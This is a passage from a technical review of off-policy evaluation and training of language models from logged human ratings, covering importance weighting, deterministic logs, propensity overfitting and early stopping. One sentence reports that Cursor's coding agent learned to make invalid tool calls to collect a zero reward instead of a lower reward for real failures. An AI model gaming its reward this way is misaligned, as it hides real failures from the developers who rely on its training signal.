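For answers that did better than average, a = 2 and b = 3. With these values, a weight of 1 stays at 1, a weight of 2 becomes 0.2, and a weight of 10 becomes almost 0. Shen and colleagues tested VESPO on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. They split each batch of fresh answers into several updates, so the later updates used answers from an outdated version of the model. With 8 updates per batch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with VESPO averaged 70.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for length normalisation with clipping. With 64 updates, the scores were 61.8% and 47.6%.

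These results matter less for a fixed log of human ratings. VESPO gives almost no weight to answers that the new model is much more likely to produce than the old one was. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the model soon generated new answers of that kind. In fully offline training, the few such answers in the log may be the best evidence about the new model, and no new ones are generated to replace them.

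Huang and colleagues make smaller updates when the weights are unreliable. In their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, the ESS collapsed shortly before training did, so their method scales the size of each update with the square root of the ESS relative to its normal level. If the ESS falls to 1% of that level, the update is a tenth as large. This limits the harm from a bad batch but does not supply the missing information.

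### Evaluation from human rankings

People often rank several answers instead of rating one. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies how to evaluate a new model using rankings of an old model's answers. In this setup, the old model produces an ordered list of K answers from a pool of L candidates, and a person reorders the list. The reward is 1 if the model and the person put the same answer first, and 0 otherwise. A model's value is the probability of a match.

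Ordinary IPS weights each ordered list by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Bhargava and colleagues reduce the variance by assuming that a person's favourite depends on which responses they see but not on the order. Suppose a person sees responses a and b and prefers b, and the new model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Given this pair, the new model would put b first with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the record contributes 0.25 instead of 0 or 1. The importance weight then only corrects for how often each model would produce the pair {a, b} in either order. If people rank the whole pool (K = L), both models always produce the same set, so every weight is 1.

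Bhargava and colleagues tried this on 500 prompts with seven stored responses each, treating Phi3 as the old model and evaluating mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3. The set-based method was the most accurate for lists of more than two responses, and ordinary IPS was the least accurate at every list length. For pairs, a reward model did well because most pairs were almost evenly matched, so guessing 0.5 was nearly right.

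This test avoids most of the difficulty with long texts because both models choose among the same seven responses, whereas a real new model would write responses outside the pool. The measure also compares a model's first choice only with that model's other responses, so a model that correctly ranks two terrible answers scores as well as one that correctly ranks two excellent ones.

Comparison data can make the weights more extreme. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses importance weights to fit a reward model to the kind of answers a changed policy would write. Each training example is a pair of answers, so its weight is the product of the two answers' weights. If both answers are 100 tokens long and have a ratio of 1.1 per token, the pair's weight is about 190 million.

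In a session with many steps, a reward for an early step needs only the ratios up to that step, but a single rating at the end needs the ratios for the entire session. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues therefore train a model to divide the final rating among the steps before applying standard estimators. This improved accuracy in tests that included brain stimulation for four people with Parkinson's disease and a tutoring system for students. However, the division is a guess, because many different sets of step rewards add up to the same rating.

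Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark is a harder test of whether logs can rank language models. They compared five policies, including the copy and one that was deliberately unhelpful, and used GPT-5's scores in place of human judgement. IPS with its weights divided by their sum ranked only 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Smoothing the weights raised the ESS above 80% for every policy, but accuracy rose only to 47%. A high ESS means little after smoothing, because setting every weight to 1 would give a perfect ESS but return the old model's average for every policy.

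Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on the log unless at least 70% of its responses are typical of the new model. Only the identical copy passed, with 80%, while the other policies had between 19% and 49%. They instead have each model write new responses, then score these with a cheap AI judge calibrated on a small set of trusted scores. This method ordered 94% of pairs correctly. Malmir and colleagues likewise use a reward model for advertising, and derive a rule for when the log covers a candidate so poorly that the company should run a live A/B test instead.

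## When the log contains no exploration

Inverse propensity scoring divides by the probability that the deployed service would show a given output. For many production systems, that probability is zero for every output except one. A translation service, for example, usually returns only its most probable translation, to spare users worse ones. This practice, called deterministic logging, is also common outside language processing. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes advertising auctions in which the ad with the highest score always wins the slot.

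Chatbots often sample tokens at random from the model's probabilities, so their logs contain some variety. But many first discard the least probable tokens at each step, which gives any answer containing a discarded token a propensity of exactly zero. Researchers use the term deficient support when the logging policy never shows some outputs that the target policy would produce, and deterministic logging is the extreme case.

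### What happens to the weights

Suppose the service behind the two-row log always answers x1 with y1 and x2 with y2. Because the choice is not random, both propensities are 1, whatever probabilities the model gave the two texts internally. For z and w the propensity μ(y|x) is 0, so the weight π(y|x)/μ(y|x) is undefined. IPS never computes this weight, since z and w do not appear in the log, and in effect it assigns both a reward of 0.

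A candidate model that keeps y1 but answers x2 with z has a true value of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. IPS gives the first record weight 1 and the second weight 0, so it estimates (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45. The deployed model scores 0.5, so a developer who trusted these numbers would reject the candidate, even though it is much better.

The general formula for this error, which Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2025), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, credit to earlier work by Sachdeva and colleagues, is

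bias = −E[ Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ],

where the sum runs over the outputs that the logging policy never shows for x. In the example it comes to −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4, which is the whole gap between 0.45 and 0.85. More ratings would not shrink it.

Yeom and colleagues prove a stronger result for when the new model is also deterministic. Each weight is then 1 if the two models agree and 0 if they disagree. If rewards are never negative, the estimate for the new model cannot exceed the average reward in the log, so IPS can never show an improvement.

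### Two worlds, one log

A cleverer formula would not help. Here are two worlds that differ only in how much users like z and w:

| Input | Output | Reward in world A | Reward in world B | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | y1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| x2 | y2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| x2 | z | 0.8 | 0 | No |
| x2 | w | 0 | 0.8 | No |

Both worlds produce the same log. The candidate that answers x2 with z is worth 0.85 in world A and 0.45 in world B. Any estimator that uses only the log must return the same number in both, so it is off by at least 0.2 in one of them.

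Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) prove in *Exploration Scavenging* that this problem can persist even when every possible output appears often somewhere in the log. In their example, there are two equally common inputs, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. The old system always takes the action with the same number as the input, so it takes each action half the time. The new policy always takes the other action.

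| Input | Old system's action and its reward | Reward of the other action, first world | Reward of the other action, second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 0 earns 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Action 1 earns 1 | 0 | 1 |

The new policy is worth 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, the largest difference possible, yet the logs are again identical. The log does not include every action in response to every input. For example, a translation service may have used a phrase thousands of times, but never in the sentences where a new model would use it.

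### When a deterministic log is enough

The problem in this example is that the old system's choice depends on the input. Langford and colleagues show that if the choice ignores the input, a log can support evaluation even without randomness. Suppose a website shows banner 0 to odd-numbered visitors and banner 1 to even-numbered ones. Each banner is then shown to a fair sample of visitors. To evaluate a new policy, we can use each banner's average reward among the visitors who saw it and for whom the new policy would also have chosen it. With 50,000 visitors per banner, their bound puts the error below about 0.05 with 95% probability.

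A translation service can choose which model to use without reading the sentence, though it can't choose a translation that way. If a company rotates through several known models on a schedule unrelated to the requests, it can treat the choice of model as the action. It can then use the log to evaluate any system that picks among those models' outputs, including one that sends legal documents to one model and casual messages to another. Such a combined system may perform better than any of the individual models.

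Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, extend the idea to systems whose past policies nobody recorded. If a system always shows ad a on Monday and always shows ad b on Tuesday, with equal traffic, the two days together look like a system that tossed a coin. The analyst estimates each propensity μ̂ from how often the ad appeared in that context over the whole period, and then computes

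V̂ = (1/n) × Σ δᵢ × mᵢ / max(μ̂(yᵢ|xᵢ), τ),

where mᵢ is 1 if the new policy would have chosen the logged output and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is a form of clipping. With τ = 0.05, no weight exceeds 20.

Kreutzer and colleagues cite this paper, along with the one by Langford and colleagues, for impossibility results, but the main theorem of this paper is a positive guarantee. With a large enough log and accurate propensities, training will find a policy about as good as the best one that chooses only outputs the old system showed reasonably often. If the propensities are exact, the estimator's expected value never exceeds the policy's true value, although it can fall far below it. Errors in the propensities weaken this protection against overestimation.

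Strehl and colleagues tested the method on about a month of records from an advertising company, with roughly 880,000 ads, 3.4 million web pages and 35 million training events. With the threshold τ set to 0.05, they estimated 0.0132 clicks per visit for the policy they trained and 0.0111 for a random choice among ads that had already appeared on the page. A conventional click predictor, choosing from all the ads, scored zero. They checked whether the predictor was finding good ads that the company had never tried, and concluded that its choices were implausible. The company's own system had a click rate of 0.0213 in the test data, higher than any of these estimates. The threshold pushes the estimates down, so the trained policy was not necessarily worse, but the log provided no evidence that it was better.

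The method requires the mix of requests and people's reactions to stay the same throughout, which is doubtful for a chatbot whose new version attracts new users. The sequence of policies also must not depend on the data used for evaluation, which excludes live training like Cursor's. Lawrence and colleagues dismissed the approach for commercial translation because those systems changed too rarely. Companies now replace their models more often, but two successive models still produce at most two outputs for each input.

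### Deterministic propensity matching

Developers who have only a deterministic log can carry on as if the missing outputs did not matter. Lawrence and colleagues call the resulting objective deterministic propensity matching (DPM). It is IPS with every propensity set to 1:

V̂_DPM(π) = (1/n) × Σ δᵢ π(yᵢ|xᵢ).

If the service showed the same output every time, 1 is the correct propensity, and the error comes from the outputs that have no weight because they were never logged. Lawrence and colleagues accept that this sampling bias is unavoidable. On the two-row log, DPM gives 0.5 to a model that keeps answering x2 with y2 and 0.45 to one that switches to z, so training would keep the bad answer. DPM also has a degenerate optimum in which every logged output with a positive reward has probability 1.

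### The reply from varied inputs

Lawrence and colleagues nevertheless argue that a deterministic log contains more exploration than it seems to, because variety in the inputs partly substitutes for randomness in the outputs. A translation system shows one output per sentence, but it can translate the same word differently in different sentences. The German word *Bank*, for example, can mean either a bank or a bench. Suppose the old system wrote "bank" in some sentences about parks and "bench" in others, and users gave low ratings to the sentences with "bank" and high ratings to those with "bench". A new model could learn to write "bench" in all of them, even though the log never contains two translations of the same sentence.

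This implicit exploration works only if the two groups of park sentences are alike in whatever decides which word is right, and the new model treats them as alike. Ratings of whole sentences must also reflect the choice of individual words. Finally, the old system must have varied its choices. If it always translated the German *Handy* as "handy" instead of "mobile phone", low ratings would show that those sentences had a problem, but the log would not contain the right word.

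The example from Langford and colleagues shows how much an estimate can depend on such assumptions. An analyst who assumes that rewards depend only on the action would conclude from the log that action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 always earns 0, so the new policy is worth 0.5. Its true value is 0 in one world and 1 in the other, yet the assumption fits the logged data perfectly in both.

Lawrence and colleagues conjecture that implicit exploration explains why deterministic logs worked about as well as randomised ones in their translation simulations. Their system was well suited to implicit exploration because it scored translations with a weighted sum of 12 or 14 features, so each rated sentence helped to set the same few weights. A modern language model also generalises from one sentence to another, but with billions of parameters it is much harder to predict which sentences it will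 treat as alike.

Kreutzer and colleagues also point to advertising, where Chapelle and Li observed in 2011 that the variety of users and web pages produced enough exploration for learning to succeed. But that was bandit learning, in which the system keeps updating as rewards arrive. If such a system overrates an ad, it shows the ad, gets few clicks and moves on to another. A model trained on a fixed log cannot make that correction. They also mention a theoretical study of the same phenomenon by Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, which again concerns bandit learning.

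### Finding randomness elsewhere

Several recent methods get randomness, or missing outputs, from outside the deployed model. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses the unpredictability of clicks. A shop or video site may always show the same ranked list to a given user, but the user might click on any item in it. The method therefore compares how likely a click on an item is under the old and new systems, instead of how likely each system is to show a given list. In one of the paper's examples, the old system always puts an item third, where users click on it 20% of the time. The new system would often move it up, raising its overall click probability to 48%. Each purchase or viewing that followed a click on this item then gets a weight of 0.48/0.2 = 2.4.

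The estimate is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new system has some chance of a click under the old one, and if what a user does after clicking does not depend on the rest of the list. In simulations, the method had much less bias than ordinary importance weighting, but by default those simulations ranked six items in lists of six, so the old system always showed everything. Tanaka and colleagues then tested the method on KuaiRec, a dataset from a video app, using ten videos and lists of six. When both systems were deterministic, some bias remained, although the method still did better than the other methods tested. A chatbot that shows only one answer gives users no other answers to click.

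Natsubori and colleagues use records from other places. For example, a hospital that has never used a treatment can learn from similar hospitals that have. Their estimator requires that at least one of those hospitals has tried the treatment on comparable patients. It also needs a reward model that correctly predicts how results differ between hospitals, but the model doesn't have to predict the results themselves correctly. They tested the estimator on 1,411 KuaiRec users and 30 videos, divided into ten artificial domains. The bias stayed small even when the old policy was deterministic for about 70% of users. With only one record per video in the domain of interest, the mean squared error was 6.79 times lower than that of the best alternative.

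The test was favourable because, although the domains differed in their mix of users, a given user's average response to a given video was the same in all of them. Real hospitals may get different results from the same treatment in similar patients. For a language model, the equivalent would be a log from another model that did show z, rated by people with similar tastes.

Yeom and colleagues, who work on advertising at the South Korean internet company NAVER, use the random variation in rival ads' scores from one auction to the next. The highest score always wins, so they estimate the distribution of the best rival score and use it to calculate a substitute for the missing propensity. In a two-week live test, their method correctly predicted whether a new model would raise or lower the click rate 92.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a simpler version that assumed a standard shape for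 the distribution. If they made one prediction a day, their method was right on 13 of the 14 days and the simpler version on 11. The two versions did not differ significantly in the size of their errors.

NAVER now uses the method to screen models before live tests. One candidate with a low score never reached that stage, so nobody found out whether the score was right. The method would be hard to apply to text, because a translation service has no rival bidders whose scores change from one request to the next.

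### Choosing a policy for the log

An operator who plans to evaluate new models later can avoid much of this trouble by deciding in advance how to vary the outputs. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows which variation makes the later IPS estimate most accurate. When the operator knows nothing about the future model or what users like, showing every option equally often best protects against the worst case, but it gives users many bad recommendations.

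If the operator knows the target policy and has good estimates of the rewards, which in their analysis are successes or failures, the best logging policy is

μ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) × √r(x, y).

Suppose one option succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the target policy would show the better one only 10% of the time. The formula gives 0.1 × √0.9 ≈ 0.095 for the better option and 0.9 × √0.1 ≈ 0.285 for the worse one, so the log should contain the better option 25% of the time. Failures contribute zero to an IPS estimate whatever their weight, so the noise comes mostly from successes, and collecting more of them at lower weights reduces it. Users also get more successes while this log is being collected, 30% against 18% if the operator ran the target policy.

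The gains can be large when there are many options. Douglas and colleagues simulated 10,000 options and evaluated a policy that chose among the ten best. Their estimate was as accurate with 1,000 records from a logging policy that concentrated on ten apparently good options as with 100,000 records from a logging policy that chose uniformly.

Adding only a little randomness can make IPS less accurate than adding none. Douglas and colleagues found that when a logging policy gives every option some probability but comes ever closer to always choosing its top option, the error of IPS grows without limit because the rare options get huge weights. Cutting off the rare options completely introduces a bias, but that bias is limited. In a simulation with 100,000 options, where the target policy chose among the top 200, the most accurate cut-off policy showed the top 181 with 1,000 records and the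 top 249 with 100,000.

### Randomising a small share of traffic

In the two-row example, a little exploration would lower the average rating only slightly, if at all. Suppose the service answers x2 with y2 98% of the time and with z and w 1% each. After 10,000 requests for x2, the log would contain about 100 ratings of z and 100 of w. The IPS estimate of the value of always answering with z would be about 0.80, with a standard error of 0.08. The average rating for x2 would rise slightly, from 0.1 to 0.106. For x1, where the usual answer is good, replacing 2% of answers with worthless ones would lower the average from 0.9 to 0.882.

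*Evaluation of Explore-Exploit Policies in Multi-result Ranking Systems* (2015) reports that a production ranking system can collect useful exploration data and get more clicks at the same time.

Long texts are harder, because random word choices produce so many different outputs that few in the log resemble what a new model would write. Lawrence and colleagues simulated an operator who sets aside 10,000 sentences for random translation and uses them to evaluate a better-adapted system. They measured quality in BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a human translation. IPS with its weights divided by their sum was off by 4.0 points on transcribed talks and 7.8 points on news. The better system's true advantage over the old one was less than 3 points in both cases.

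An operator can get more from the same traffic by randomising between a few complete answers. If the deployed model answers 90% of requests and each of two candidates answers 5%, every candidate's answer has a propensity of at least 0.05 and a weight of at most 20, however long it is. But this is close to an ordinary A/B test, and users see text from models that nobody has yet tried on the public.

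Kreutzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods of safe exploration from other fields, which guide the experiments without sacrificing quality. How well such methods protect users depends on how "safe" is defined. Douglas and colleagues cite a definition by Wan and colleagues under which a logging policy is safe if its average reward is at least a fixed proportion of a baseline policy's. If that proportion is 95%, an operator could replace 5% of the baseline's answers with worthless ones and still comply. That may be acceptable for song recommendations, but it would not be for a medical chatbot, where a few dangerous answers could do serious harm without noticeably changing the average.

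For such a system, the operator would need to check each answer before users see it and exclude the riskiest requests from exploration. The checks also change the propensities. If the service picks one of five answers with equal probability and a filter removes one, each of the remaining four has a propensity of 0.25, and a log that still records 0.2 will make every weight 25% too large. Answers that the filter blocks stay outside the support, so the log can never be used to check whether the filter was wrong to block them.

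## How training comes to reinforce low-reward answers

Varied outputs make a log more informative, but the developer still has to choose a training objective. The obvious choice is to maximize the policy's estimated value. With IPS or DPM estimates and ratings from 0 to 1, this raises the probability of almost every logged answer, including answers that people disliked.

### The theorem and its proof

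In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence and colleagues prove that both IPS and DPM are highest when every logged output with a positive reward has probability 1 (Theorem 1).

The proof is short. Write πᵢ for π(yᵢ|xᵢ) and μᵢ for the propensity. The IPS estimate is

(1/n) × Σ δᵢ πᵢ/μᵢ.

No probability exceeds 1, so record i contributes at most δᵢ/μᵢ to the sum. If its reward δᵢ is positive, it reaches that maximum only when πᵢ = 1, because raising πᵢ to 1 from any lower value increases the estimate by a positive amount, δᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/(μᵢn). The same proof holds for DPM with every μᵢ set to 1.

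The size of the reward makes no difference, so an answer rated 0.01 ends up with the same probability as one rated 1. The proof assumes that all logged outputs can reach probability 1 at the same time. This requires a sufficiently flexible model and a log in which no input appears with two different outputs, since the probabilities of those outputs cannot add up to more than 1.

Here are the estimates for three policies on the two-row log. All of them answer x1 with y1.

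| Answer to x2 | True value | DPM | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| y2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| z | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| w | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

Both objectives give a higher score to the policy that keeps y2, and neither distinguishes z from w. But they fail in different ways. DPM undervalues the switch to z. On a deterministic log, its optimum repeats the deployed model's answers, except perhaps where an answer was rated exactly 0, so training on even a year of ratings could reproduce the old model.

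IPS instead overvalues the policy that copies the log. Its estimate is (0.9/0.5 + 0.1/0.1)/2 = 1.4, although no reward exceeds 1. The proof that IPS is unbiased applies only to a policy chosen before anyone looks at the log. For a policy that always answers x2 with y2, the record for x2 contributes 0.1/0.1 = 1 in the 10% of logs where the old model showed y2, and 0 in the rest. The average is 0.1, which is the reward for y2. But training selects the policy using the log, and it selects y2 because y2 was logged.

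Dividing by propensities also narrows the gap between good and bad answers. The rewards of y1 and y2 differ by a factor of 9, but after division they are 1.8 and 1. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) constructs a case where the gap disappears. The old system shows a good answer 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, and their rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, so every logged answer has a weighted reward of 1. Maximising IPS then means copying the log, and the ratings have no influence.

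### Why a small positive reward pushes upward

In the policy gradient, the reward multiplies ∇ log π(y|x), so any positive reward pushes an output's probability up. This is harmless when the model samples its own outputs, because better outputs get stronger pushes. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, those pushes lower a poor output's probability by more than its own reward raises it.

For the same reason, adding a constant c to every reward changes nothing on average. With y drawn from π, the extra term in the gradient is

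E[ c ∇ log π(y|x) ] = c × Σ π(y|x) × ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = c × ∇ Σ π(y|x) = c × ∇1 = 0.

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), a paper on training models that process images and text, shows that the constant still adds noise, with a variance that eventually grows with the square of the constant. Because the terms cancel only on average, an unlucky series of samples can still do lasting damage. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that one policy-gradient method sometimes settles on a suboptimal policy even with fresh samples.

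With a log, the sum over outputs has only one term, for the output that the user saw, so nothing cancels. Suppose a model gives each of the three answers to x2 a probability of 1/3. The model computes a score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. The table shows the direction in which training moves each score.

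| Answer | Reward | Fresh samples with true rewards (average) | The logged record of y2 (DPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y2 | 0.1 | −0.067 | +0.022 |
| z | 0.8 | +0.167 | −0.011 |
| w | 0 | −0.100 | −0.011 |

Training on fresh samples lowers the score of y2, because its reward of 0.1 is below the model's current average reward of 0.3. Training on the log raises the score of y2 and lowers the scores of the excellent answer z and the worthless answer w by the same amount. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the column for fresh samples unchanged but make the changes from the log 11 times as large.

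Lawrence and colleagues describe the same defect in terms of probabilities. Raising the probability of every logged output by the same small amount increases the DPM objective but makes the model no better at separating good translations from bad ones.

Language-model developers often maximise the reward-weighted log-probability, Σ δᵢ log πᵢ, instead. *RIFT* (2026) presents this as an extension of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which gives every training sample the same positive weight. The logarithm rises with the probability, so the maximum is again at probability 1 for every output with a positive reward. Adding c to all rewards adds c × Σ log πᵢ to the objective, and Σ log πᵢ is the standard objective for imitating the logged outputs. A developer who scores answers from 1 to 2 rather than 0 to 1 therefore gets a model that imitates the old model more closely, even though people's judgements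 are the same.

### Propensity overfitting

The importance weights should average about 1 for any policy chosen in advance. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) uses the term propensity overfitting for training that improves the estimate by changing the sum of the weights instead of finding better outputs. In ordinary overfitting, a model fits chance patterns in the rewards. Propensity overfitting can occur even if every rating is accurate.

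One example has equal numbers of inputs and outputs, say 100 of each, numbered from 1 to 100. An output gets a reward of 2 if its number matches the input and 1 otherwise, and the logging policy picks outputs uniformly at random. If no input repeats, a policy that copies every logged output gives each record a weight of 100. Its estimated value is therefore at least 100, while the best possible policy has a true value of 2. In supervised learning, by contrast, an overfitted model's estimated score stays within the range of possible scores.

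A simple check is whether the average weight is close to 1. For the policy that copies the two-row log, the weights are 2 and 10, which average 6. The check fails on a deterministic log, where copying every output gives an average of exactly 1 and the better policy, which switches to z, looks suspicious with an average of 0.5.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can cause the opposite failure. If a developer subtracts 1 from the ratings in the two-row log, they become −0.1 and −0.9. A policy now gets the highest estimate, 0, by giving no probability to either the good answer y1 or the bad answer y2.

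Swaminathan and Joachims tested both versions on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. They simulated a log by sampling labels from a weak classifier and trained with counterfactual risk minimisation. They measured error as the average number of wrong labels per test item.

| Dataset (number of labels) | Logging policy: errors | Positive rewards: mean weight | Positive rewards: errors | Negative rewards: mean weight | Negative rewards: errors |
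|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (6) | 1.51 | 1.78 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 2.06 |
| Yeast (14) | 5.58 | 5.35 | 4.52 | 0.03 | 5.44 |
| TMC (22) | 3.44 | 2.80 | 2.15 | 0.00 | 17.31 |
| LYRL (4) | 1.46 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 2.40 |

With positive rewards, the weights were too large on every dataset, but the trained classifier still beat the logging policy each time. The conditions of Theorem 1 did not hold, because the models were linear and could not fit every logged output, and each item appeared in the log four times with freshly sampled labels. Negative rewards did much more damage, since a model that avoids the logged outputs can produce anything else, while one that copies them is at worst about as bad as the logging policy. On TMC, the classifier trained with negative rewards got 17 of 22 labels wrong, compared with 11 on average for coin tosses.

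### Answers rated zero

Kreutzer and colleagues distinguish two forms of degenerate behaviour. In one, training encourages every output with a positive reward, as Theorem 1 describes. In the other, training cannot actively discourage bad outputs because rewards are never negative, so training ignores even the worst outputs, which have a reward of 0.

If a developer maps a five-star scale evenly onto the range from 0 to 1, two stars become 0.25. Most people would regard two stars as a complaint, yet the rating pushes the answer's probability up a quarter as hard as five stars would. One star becomes 0 and has no effect. If y2 had received one star and the new model started out giving it a probability of 90%, training on that record would leave it at 90%. Training on other records might change that probability through shared parameters, but the direction would not depend on the rating. Because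 a reward of zero is neutral, Cursor's coding agent also learned to make invalid tool calls, which earned zero, when real failures earned less.

The remedies also differ. Dividing by the sum of the weights (self-normalisation) counters the tendency to reinforce low-reward outputs, while subtracting a reference reward lets training make outputs less likely when their reward falls below it.

In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) report an experiment in which bad outputs are only ignored. Their system turned questions about places into database queries for OpenStreetMap, a public map. Nine people checked 995 queries, and a query received a reward of 1 if they marked every part correct and 0 otherwise. With these rewards, the optimum in Theorem 1 is harmless on the logged questions, because it gives probability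 1 only to correct queries. DPM raised the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a 100-point scale, from 57.45 to 58.04, a small but statistically significant improvement.

However, training ignored the 464 queries with at least one error. Results from a larger simulated log of 22,765 questions suggest that such queries can help. Ordinary supervised training on the correct queries alone gained 5.77 points, and rewarding the correct tokens in wrong queries as well gained 6.40. DPM on whole queries gained only 4.35, although it learned from the same correct queries. This is probably because DPM multiplies each update by the output's current probability, so it learns slowly from correct queries to which the model assigns low probability.

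### When more data helps

If inputs repeat and the deployed model varies its answers, IPS comes to favor the better answer as data accumulates. Suppose the old model answers x2 with z 90% of the time and with y2 10%. With one record of each, the weighted rewards are 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 for z and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for y2. Because the two probabilities must sum to 1, training gives all the probability to y2, the worse answer. After 1,000 requests for x2, the log will contain about 900 records of z and 100 of y2. The weighted rewards then total about 800 for z and 100 for y2, so training favors z.

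Swaminathan and Joachims saw this effect in the Yeast data. They sampled labels for each training item between 1 and 256 times, and test errors fell as the number of samples rose.

Because long texts rarely repeat, randomised logging may not be enough. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove this for a very simple model that copies the logged answer to the most similar input, provided that answer had a positive reward. Suppose there are always two possible answers, with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, and the old system picks each half of the time. The trained model then also gives the worse answer half of the time, and its average reward is 0.5 however large the log becomes. If the old system had picked the better answer 90% of the time, the trained model's average reward would be 0.74. More exploration therefore makes this model worse, because it copies random choices as if they were correct labels.

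Brandfonbrener and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for neural networks. They found the problem in an experiment where each logged action was a guess at which of ten categories an image belonged to. Most studies give a correct guess a reward of 1 and a wrong guess 0, which hides the failure because a guess with a reward of 0 has no effect on training. When correct guesses received 1.1 and wrong ones 0.1, the trained network did much worse than with 0.9 and −0.1. Many other tests of logged learning use rewards of 1 and 0, so good results there are weak evidence that a method can handle graded ratings.

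With a deterministic log, a thousand ratings of 0.1 for y2 leave the DPM optimum where it was after one.

The model might still learn from different inputs, but DPM can favor a common mistake over a rare correct answer because it compares total rewards instead of averages. Take the German word *Bank* again, and suppose the new model treats all sentences about parks alike, so it must use one translation for all of them. Users rate sentences with "bank" 0.2 and sentences with "bench" 0.8. If both translations are equally common in the log, DPM favors "bench". But if the old system wrote "bank" in five of every six sentences, the rewards for "bank" total 1.0 for every 0.8 for "bench", and DPM favors "bank". Doubling the size of the log would double both totals, so DPM would still favor "bank".

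### What early stopping can do

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and stopping before training reaches the degenerate state. The two-row log is an example of why this can work. Suppose a model has one adjustable number for each input, the log-odds of the logged answer. The model starts with the old model's probabilities, 50% for y1 and 10% for y2, and follows the gradient in very small steps.

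| Objective | Probability of y2 when y1 reaches 90% | Time for y2 to reach 90%, as a multiple of the time for y1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPM | 11% | 18 |
| Reward-weighted log-probability | 22% | 12 |
| IPS | 22% | 3.6 |

With DPM, the developer could stop when y1 reaches 90% and would hardly notice that y2 had become more likely. The window for stopping is much narrower with IPS, because the low propensity of y2 makes its probability rise faster. A smaller learning rate makes training take more steps along the same path, which gives the developer more chances to stop at a good point.

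If training continues, both answers approach certainty. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this with the committal rate, which is how fast a policy approaches certainty when an algorithm trains repeatedly on the same action. In this example, after a long time t, the total probability of all other answers is about 1/(δt) under DPM. With one-ninth of the reward, the process takes nine times as long but does not stop.

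When a model trains on real logs, no single stopping point works well for every question. Twenty identical records with a reward of 0.1 push up an answer's probability about as strongly as two records with a reward of 1. By the time the model has learned a good answer to a rare question, it may also have learned a bad answer to a common one.

The developer also needs a way to know when to stop training. Lawrence and colleagues chose the learning rate and the stopping point by comparing the system's output with human translations of 1,000 to 3,000 validation sentences. Lawrence and Riezler tested their parser every 100 updates on development questions whose correct queries they knew. A developer who has only a log has no such answers. If the log is deterministic, setting part of it aside and scoring models on that part with DPM is no substitute, because the score again favours copying the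 old model. A small set of correct answers, or new human ratings of output from a few candidate models, would be much more useful.

### Positively weighted samples in language models

Some current methods for training language models give bad answers no weight. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), a recent copy of the model writes several answers to each prompt. Each correct answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the share that were correct, and incorrect answers get 0. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, each of the two has a weight of 4, and the update is the plain average of their gradients. This avoids the worst of the problem because raising the probability of correct answers takes probability from other answers to the same prompt, and because the model keeps producing new answers. Training on a log with one answer per prompt lacks both advantages.

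Positive-only training can still go wrong. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that when training reinforced only the correct answers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, its responses became shorter until it gave just the final answer, without reasoning. Training only on negative samples made the model explore more widely, but it sometimes wrote gibberish.

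A partly bad answer can also get a positive reward. *FAPO* (2025) studies "flawed positives", in which the final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. Their share stayed at around 30% throughout training. They helped the model improve quickly at first, but later they could keep its reasoning unreliable.

Even subtracting the average reward does not always stop training from reinforcing bad answers. If every answer to a prompt fails, with rewards of 0.1 and 0.3, the answer with 0.3 is above average and becomes more likely. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a 2025 method called CoRPO that prevents this by never subtracting less than a minimum acceptable reward.

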